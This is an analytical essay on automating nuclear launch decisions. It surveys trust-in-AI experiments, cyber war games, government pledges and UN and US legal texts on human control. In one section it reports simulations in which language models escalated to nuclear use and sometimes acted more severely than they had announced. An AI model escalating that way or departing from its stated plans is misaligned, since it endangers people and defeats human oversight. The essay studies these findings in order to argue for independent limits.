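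High stakes may push people the other way. *Black Box Warfare* describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel (abstract reproduced in Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*). The researchers built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested how it affected combat decisions. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion instead of the automation bias many people fear. The aversion was especially strong when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

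If this also applies to nuclear weapons, a president might distrust a machine that recommended killing millions of people, which would be a considerable safeguard during a false alarm. But aversion can also cause disasters. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Similarly, software that reports no attack would not protect a country if its leaders didn't believe it.

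General suspicion of machines is therefore a poor substitute for judgement. A president who distrusts all machines is less likely to launch by mistake, but he also retaliates less reliably because he is less likely to accept a correct recommendation. A president with good judgement would usually reject false recommendations to launch and accept correct ones. To do that, he needs some evidence besides the recommendation itself, and enough time to look at it.

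The Israeli researchers found that explaining the AI's output reduced people's aversion to it. In manual mode, explanations would probably raise b, but they might also raise a. A clear, confident account of why the software had detected an attack could be just as persuasive when the data were false. Explanations would be safer if they also included conflicting evidence, such as a radar that should have detected the missiles but had not.

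A small survey experiment came closer to the nuclear case. Its 113 participants faced a situation like Stanislav Petrov's in 1983, in which an AI system indicated that a nuclear attack was likely, but early-warning data they could read themselves suggested otherwise. The author took the results to support the worry that automation bias could make AI destabilising even when a person keeps the final decision. The experiment had too few participants and no real danger, so its results cannot predict what a president would do. But its design is right because it sets the AI system's advice against evidence that people can check.

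Participants in the aircraft studies had to make their own identification before they received any advice. Warning officers could likewise record what they thought the sensors showed before seeing the software's conclusion, and tell the president if the two disagreed. This would use some of the time the software is meant to save, but without it, officers who agree with the software may only be repeating its conclusion.

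### War games with a vulnerable command system

Schwartz and Horowitz's respondents considered an automated system that someone else had already built. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, reports on war games that tested what people do when their own command system is in danger. The 580 players included military officers, government officials and academics from around the world.

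The players worked in groups to manage a crisis between nuclear powers. Some groups had a cyber exploit that could break into the enemy's NC3, and some learned that their own NC3 was vulnerable. This let the researchers compare two theories. One is that leaders who fear losing their command system might rush to use their weapons first. The other is that the greater danger might come from leaders who think they can disable the enemy's command system.

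The results mostly supported the second theory. Vulnerability did not make groups rush to use nuclear weapons. But many groups that had an exploit used it, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 percent of them launched a nuclear attack, according to the summary in Schwartz and Horowitz. Schneider and her colleagues concluded that overconfidence in such exploits was the greater danger, because it encouraged attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

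Vulnerability also encouraged players to pre-delegate or automate launch authority. Schneider and her colleagues considered this a secondary danger because it makes an accidental launch more likely. The finding is also some of the best experimental support for Horowitz's theory that insecure countries are the most likely to automate. The players had the same worry as Lowther and McGiffin and were drawn to similar remedies.

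A dead hand might deter attackers who think they can disable the other side's command. But it is also software, and an attacker with an exploit against it might be just as confident of disabling it. The results therefore support making command systems harder to break into at least as much as automating them. Fixing a vulnerability would make attackers less confident and defenders less inclined to automate, without adding a new way to launch by mistake.

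Players in a war game know that nobody will die, so they may take risks that real leaders would not, or act out what they think a nuclear crisis is like. Even an exact rate of nuclear use in the games would therefore be weak evidence of how often real governments would launch. The comparison between groups is more reliable, because all the groups knew they were playing a game but only some had an exploit.

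### Language models in simulated crises

Two studies from 2024 tested an earlier generation of language models in simulated crises. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China, and that the models' choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed.

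In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and longer games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's choice beforehand. The options ranged from complete surrender, through diplomacy and conventional fighting, to all-out nuclear war.

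Payne also included accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with a more severe one. The game reported the accident to that model but showed its opponent only the resulting action.

The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation. Each played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself.

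| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic nuclear attack or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). The exception was the game in which GPT-5.2 played itself. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident made an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 more severe.

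The 95 percent figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne counts every action from tactical use upwards, and his scale puts a threat of strategic attack above tactical use. A model that went straight to such a threat would therefore count, even if it never used a nuclear weapon. In one game, Claude justified this threat partly on the grounds that it stayed "below actual nuclear use". The models were plainly willing to escalate very far, but 95 percent is better read as the share of games that reached at least the level of tactical use on Payne's scale.

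Nuclear threats and attacks seldom made the other side retreat. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after only 18 percent of those at the level of tactical use or above. The models' options included eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to complete surrender, but no model ever chose one.

Believing an opponent's threats did not reliably make a model cautious either. Claude's opponents rated it highly credible, but when it played itself, the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. GPT-5.2 had similar ratings, but its game against itself lasted all 40 turns without any nuclear use. These single games cannot establish a pattern, but they suggest that how credible a player is matters less than what its opponents believe it will do. GPT-5.2's opponents believed it would show restraint and took advantage of this.

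Deadlines made a large difference. In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use 17 percent of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75 percent. Its opponents had often learned to expect restraint, and some predicted further restraint just before GPT-5.2 escalated sharply.

There are good reasons not to treat these rates as forecasts. The rules rewarded escalation, because territory moved towards whichever side took the more severe action. In some scenarios, models were told that their opportunity might not come again. The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable and very tolerant of risk, which may explain some of Gemini's talk of using unpredictability as a tool. Payne replies that the models played both leaders and kept their own styles, so the descriptions cannot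 explain everything. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of its scenario. All three models also have successors, which may behave differently.

### What this means for a rule fixed in advance

Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. In Lowther and McGiffin's 2024 design, the software could order only a response the president had already chosen. The models' readiness to escalate is therefore weak evidence against this design, but much stronger evidence against letting a language model choose the response or relying on one to advise the president in manual mode.

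The 2024 design leaves software to judge what kind of attack is under way, and the simulations are more relevant to that judgement. A program that only compares missile tracks with stored patterns has little in common with GPT-5.2. But designers might want a more general model that combines sensor data with intelligence reports and political events, since human officers have used such context to recognise false alarms. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently with a deadline than without one, even though it commanded the same forces. A similar model could pass every test in calm conditions and still behave differently in a crisis, when the president would have switched the system to automatic.

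A launch system needs limits that do not depend on the model's behaviour, such as separate equipment that blocks any order not on the president's list. A limit learned in training is only a tendency, and pressure can overcome it. GPT-5.2's restraint weakened when it was about to lose, although it never deliberately chose all-out war. Payne suspects that this restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people approve of, but he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI.

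The model's announced plans cannot replace such limits. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low. In the middle range of the escalation scale, 70 percent of its actions were more severe than it had announced, and at the highest levels 60 percent were. Engineers who saw a system follow its announced plans in minor incidents could wrongly expect it to do the same in a major one.

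A system that stays within its limits can still produce a result that nobody chose. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes and described them as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule then turned them into all-out nuclear war. A president's limited response could fail in the same way if a fault sent the wrong order, or if a rival could not tell a limited strike from the start of a larger one.

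## What governments have promised about human control

The United States, Britain, France and China have promised to keep people in control of the use of nuclear weapons. Automatic mode seems to break that promise, but the wording of the pledges varies, and some could be read to allow a president to make the decision in advance.

### The national pledges

The broadest pledge is in a 2022 UN working paper by the United States, Britain and France. As Shanahan quotes it, they promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and advice that reach a leader. The three governments describe this as long-standing policy, and the paper does not mention artificial intelligence.

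The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, made a similar promise for the United States alone, to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. A person in the loop usually has to act before a system can proceed, whereas a person "on the loop" watches the system and can stop it.

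China's commitment is narrower. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). This covers only the decision itself and leaves each country free to automate the warnings and advice that inform it.

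None of these pledges is a treaty, and governments can quietly drop such language. Shanahan notes that the State Department's first draft of a declaration on responsible military AI included the sentence about informing and executing nuclear decisions. The published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

The General Assembly's text notes the American, Chinese, British and French pledges, urges other governments to make similar ones, and lists none from Russia. The lack of a listed Russian pledge does not show that Russia lets software make launch decisions. If officers in a bunker must order any launch through Perimeter, Russia could make the same promise as China without changing anything.

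The other four nuclear-armed states have said less about machines. India's published 2003 doctrine allows only civilian political leaders to authorise retaliation, but it does not say whether they could do so before an attack. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it cannot easily make a public promise about how it controls them. Pakistan gave some of its views when explaining its vote at the UN in 2025. By contrast, North Korea's 2022 law provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command.

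### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on artificial intelligence in nuclear command systems. It demanded human control and oversight of those systems until countries eliminate nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not legally binding.

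The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the states that voted against were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The United States, Britain and France voted against a resolution that cited their own pledges. They said it ignored the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. China gave similar reasons for abstaining. Russia said the Assembly should not discuss the subject until the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan thought the resolution left out risks beyond the command system and overlooked differences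 in how countries run their systems and how much they disclose.

These explanations mostly concern who should set the rules and how far they should reach, and none defends launch by machine. The resolution also covers more than the earlier pledges because it demands human control of the whole command system, including communications equipment that is already heavily automated. The American delegation objected more broadly to a companion resolution on military AI, saying it risked leading to a "global governance regime" for the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

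### The review conference of 2026

Supporters of human control tried again in spring 2026, at the conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) every few years. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea backed some version of the human-control language. Cambodia said that no government can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system.

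One draft called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapons. Elbahtimy (2026) explains in *One Day To Go* that the next version, circulated on 21 May, replaced this with a general mention of discussions on the risks and benefits of emerging technologies. Russia had called the reference to human control unnecessary and, according to InDepthNews, was the only state to oppose it in the earlier drafts.

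Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to leave human responsibility unsettled so that they can bargain with it. That may be true of Russia, but it is harder to believe of the four powers that had already made the promise. The conference worked by consensus, so one determined objector could get a sentence removed. However, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to cut specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The four other than Russia may not have fought very hard for the commitment on human control.

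The sentence would not have taken effect anyway, because the conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, mainly due to a dispute over wording about Iran. The next conference is due in 2031. Later in the year, 75 states that support the separate treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control at a meeting, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), a Telugu-language news report. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

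### What American law requires

Congress first wrote a rule on AI in nuclear weapons systems into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, the annual act that sets policy for the Pentagon. Section 1638, headed *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. It also supports the use of AI in early warning, communications and planning. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, says no earlier law covered AI in these systems.

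Some members of Congress had wanted the act to go further. The House version declared a policy of keeping a human in the loop, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group in Washington. In the Senate, Edward Markey proposed an amendment that applied the same phrase to all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions (Congressional Record, 2024). The enacted text mentions only execution, so it hardly addresses software that warns a president of an incoming attack. It is also a statement of policy, with no penalty or enforcement procedure.

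In 2025, while working on the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the House Armed Services Committee asked the defence secretary to report by the end of December on plans for bringing AI into nuclear command, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2026 HASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* describes nuclear provisions of the final act, including a permanent requirement to deploy at least 400 ICBMs. It mentions no new rule on AI in nuclear command, but it covers only selected provisions.

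A stricter rule appeared in the Senate's draft bill for fiscal year 2027, which the Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft in effect prohibits AI from launching nuclear weapons or using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The ban on nuclear launch is absolute if that phrase applies only to lethal force, but if it applies to both, a lawyer could argue that a president's peacetime choices supply the appropriate judgment. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the same bill directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. The draft has no legal force unless both chambers pass it and it becomes law.

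### Where the military says it uses AI

American commanders describe AI as a tool for handling information. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" but keep it subordinate to human authority. A year later, his successor said that AI was "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and helped analyse large streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

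These statements give the launch decision to people, but they don't specify which parts of the warning process use AI. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. The 2026 statement does not contradict him, because STRATCOM also does other work, such as planning and intelligence. But Shanahan also argued that software used in that other work could shape what a president believes without the president being told. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many others feed information to them, so a promise covering everything that informs the launch decision would be harder to keep than one covering only the decision itself.

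### Whether automatic mode keeps the promise

Lowther and McGiffin claim that their 2024 design gives AI no decision-making authority because the president chooses the responses in advance and controls the switch. On this reading, the machine carries out a human decision, much as a missile's guidance computer does after launch. The president also has days to think about his choice, far longer than he would have during an attack.

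The opposing reading is that a conditional choice becomes a decision to use nuclear weapons only when someone judges that the condition has been met. If a president records that he would answer an attack on the silos with a certain strike, that alone does not launch anything. In automatic mode, the judgement that such an attack is happening comes from software. A landmine is a closer comparison than a guidance computer, because the soldier who lays it decides that it should explode under an enemy but does not judge who steps on it. The person who fires a guided missile already knows what he is attacking and why.

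The table applies both readings to the main texts.

| Text | Case that automatic mode complies | Case that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French paper, 2022 | The president chose the response and can switch the system off | No person takes part in assessing the attack or authorising the strike |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The president decided in advance | Nobody decides about this attack |
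| Section 1638 | The president switched the system on, and launch crews may still turn keys | His action came before the attack, and the crews would be obeying a machine |
| Resolution 80/23 | The system carries out a decision and does not initiate one | The system determines when the decision takes effect |

Automatic mode clearly fails to meet the 2022 wording, because the software alone would assess the attack, which is critical to informing the decision, and authorise the strike, which is critical to executing it. The American promise in the posture review also covers decisions to end nuclear use, and a system that keeps matching new attacks to approved strikes leaves those decisions to the software too.

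The Biden-Xi sentence could be read the more permissive way, though neither government is likely to have meant that. If China announced a system that could launch at the United States without anyone in Beijing judging whether the warning was real, American officials would be very unlikely to accept that China had kept its word.

A government lawyer could argue that automatic mode satisfies Section 1638, because the missile crews who received its launch order would still take "positive human actions" in executing it. Crews turn their keys when they receive a valid order and have no means of judging whether an attack is real, so their actions would protect against a stray electrical signal but not against a false alarm. To prevent automatic launch, a rule would need to require a person with access to the warning data to confirm the attack.

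Switching the system to automatic during a crisis comes closer to human control than choosing responses in peacetime, because the president would know who the adversary was and how dangerous the situation had become. He would still be judging the crisis rather than the attack, and the false alarms of the Cold War show how much those can differ. If he could also cancel a launch after the system detected an attack, he would be "on the loop". That might satisfy a promise of "human control", but not a promise of a human in the loop, because the missiles would launch if he did nothing.

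Manual mode complies with all these texts on the launch decision. It fulfills the promise about "informing" only if officers still check the software's account of an attack before it reaches the president.

### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to direct attacks at military targets. Its rule of proportionality also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States accepts that both rules apply to its nuclear weapons. In 1996, the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide whether this was true in an extreme case of self-defence, in which a state's survival was at stake.

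These rules allow preparation. Lawyers already review the options in the black book, and no president could work out the civilian harm from a large strike in ten minutes. Supporters of the proposal can fairly say that a peacetime review is likely to be more careful than any review a president could do during an attack.

But the answer can change between the review and the launch. Suppose a president approves a strike on 100 enemy silos near towns when every silo holds a missile. The enemy then attacks, firing 90 of the missiles. The strike would now destroy ten missiles and 90 empty silos, but its fallout would harm about as many civilians as before, so it might no longer be proportionate. Software could in principle count the launches and drop the empty silos from the target list, but someone would have to decide beforehand how many civilian deaths destroying each remaining missile would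 justify. Commanders are also supposed to call off an attack when it becomes clear that it would break the rules, and in automatic mode there may be nobody able to do so.

The right of self-defence raises a simpler version of the same difficulty, because it depends on an actual or imminent attack, and the software has to judge whether there is one. If it wrongly detected an attack, the president could say he had honestly relied on a tested system. That might reduce his personal blame, but the country would still have attacked another without cause.

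### Whose choices the system would carry out

Sole presidential authority does not rule out advance decisions. Eisenhower authorised commanders to act without him, and a president who can delegate to a general could argue that he can also leave a standing order. But only the current president holds that authority, and the stored choices may be a predecessor's.

Lowther and McGiffin place the planning meetings after the election but do not explain what happens to the previous president's choices when the office changes hands at noon on inauguration day. If they stay in force, as most presidential orders do until someone cancels them, the system could launch a strike that the new president had never seen or had campaigned against. If they lapse, there is no automatic response until the new president has worked through the scenarios. A new British prime minister can write new letters of last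 resort at once, but working through a comprehensive set of scenarios takes much longer than writing a letter.

If a decapitating attack kills the president, the vice president immediately holds sole authority to order or refuse a strike. Automatic mode would still carry out the dead president's choices, even though the vice president would have the legal right to decide otherwise. The same conflict arises when a president hands over his powers for an hour to have surgery.

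Some of this is easy to fix. The choices could expire with the president's term, and the vice president could attend the meetings and record separate choices. But the system would then have to know who was president at each moment of an attack on Washington, which could be very hard to establish. A successor could still prevent an automatic launch only by reaching the switch in time.

### Checking a promise about software

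Inspectors can count missiles and satellites can photograph silos, but a promise of human control is harder to verify because the difference between manual and automatic mode may be one setting in a computer. Proving that no automatic system exists is even harder than proving that one is switched on, because a government would have to show every route by which an order could reach its forces. Doing so would also show an enemy where to attack, and engineers could still change the software afterwards.

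Most of the proposed confidence-building measures therefore do not involve the software. The General Assembly asked nuclear-armed states to publish their policies and voluntarily explain how they carry them out. Shanahan recommends public statements by leaders, along with official and unofficial talks. One draft of the 2026 NPT document would have gone further, with agreements on notification and data exchange. The later draft asked the nuclear powers only to "explore voluntary measures", though it added review conference sessions where other states could question each of the five recognised nuclear powers separately.

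Exchanging launch notices and warning data looks more useful than describing algorithms, because a rival can check a notice against its own sensor data. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other of long-range missile tests. Washington and Moscow later agreed to open a joint centre for sharing early-warning data, but it never began work. Such measures would make false alarms less dangerous whether or not the system receiving them was automatic. New talks do not look close. At the 2026 conference, the United States proposed multilateral discussions on strategic stability, and China's representative replied that his country had "no interest in them".

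Critics of unverifiable pledges argue that governments can easily make them and secretly break them without penalty. A rival might therefore learn little from one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rival sees a 10 percent chance that a country has an automatic system. It thinks that countries without such a system make the pledge 90 percent of the time, and that countries with one do so 60 percent of the time, because lying is easy. A pledge then lowers the rival's estimate from 10 percent to about 7 percent.

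A refusal is stronger evidence, raising the estimate to about 31 percent. But governments also refuse for other reasons, such as dislike of UN oversight. If 60 percent of countries with an automatic system would refuse, and 50 percent of those without one, a refusal raises the estimate to only about 12 percent. Russia's objections are therefore weak evidence that it has such a system.

Shanahan is concerned that agreement about the launch decision draws attention away from AI in the rest of the process. A government could fully keep its promise of human control while its leaders acted on false information from software they did not know about.

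The better argument for pledges is their effect at home, which does not depend on a rival believing them. A public commitment gives officers and engineers a reason to object if someone proposes removing the human step, and it gives legislators a standard to write into law, as Markey tried to do. The effect is modest, because a president could still abandon the policy.

Verification also matters less for Lowther and McGiffin's proposal than for a secret dead hand, because the president would tell the adversary when he switched to automatic response. The adversary would learn without inspectors that the United States had abandoned its 2022 promise, but it would learn this during a nuclear crisis, when it had the most reason to question other American assurances.
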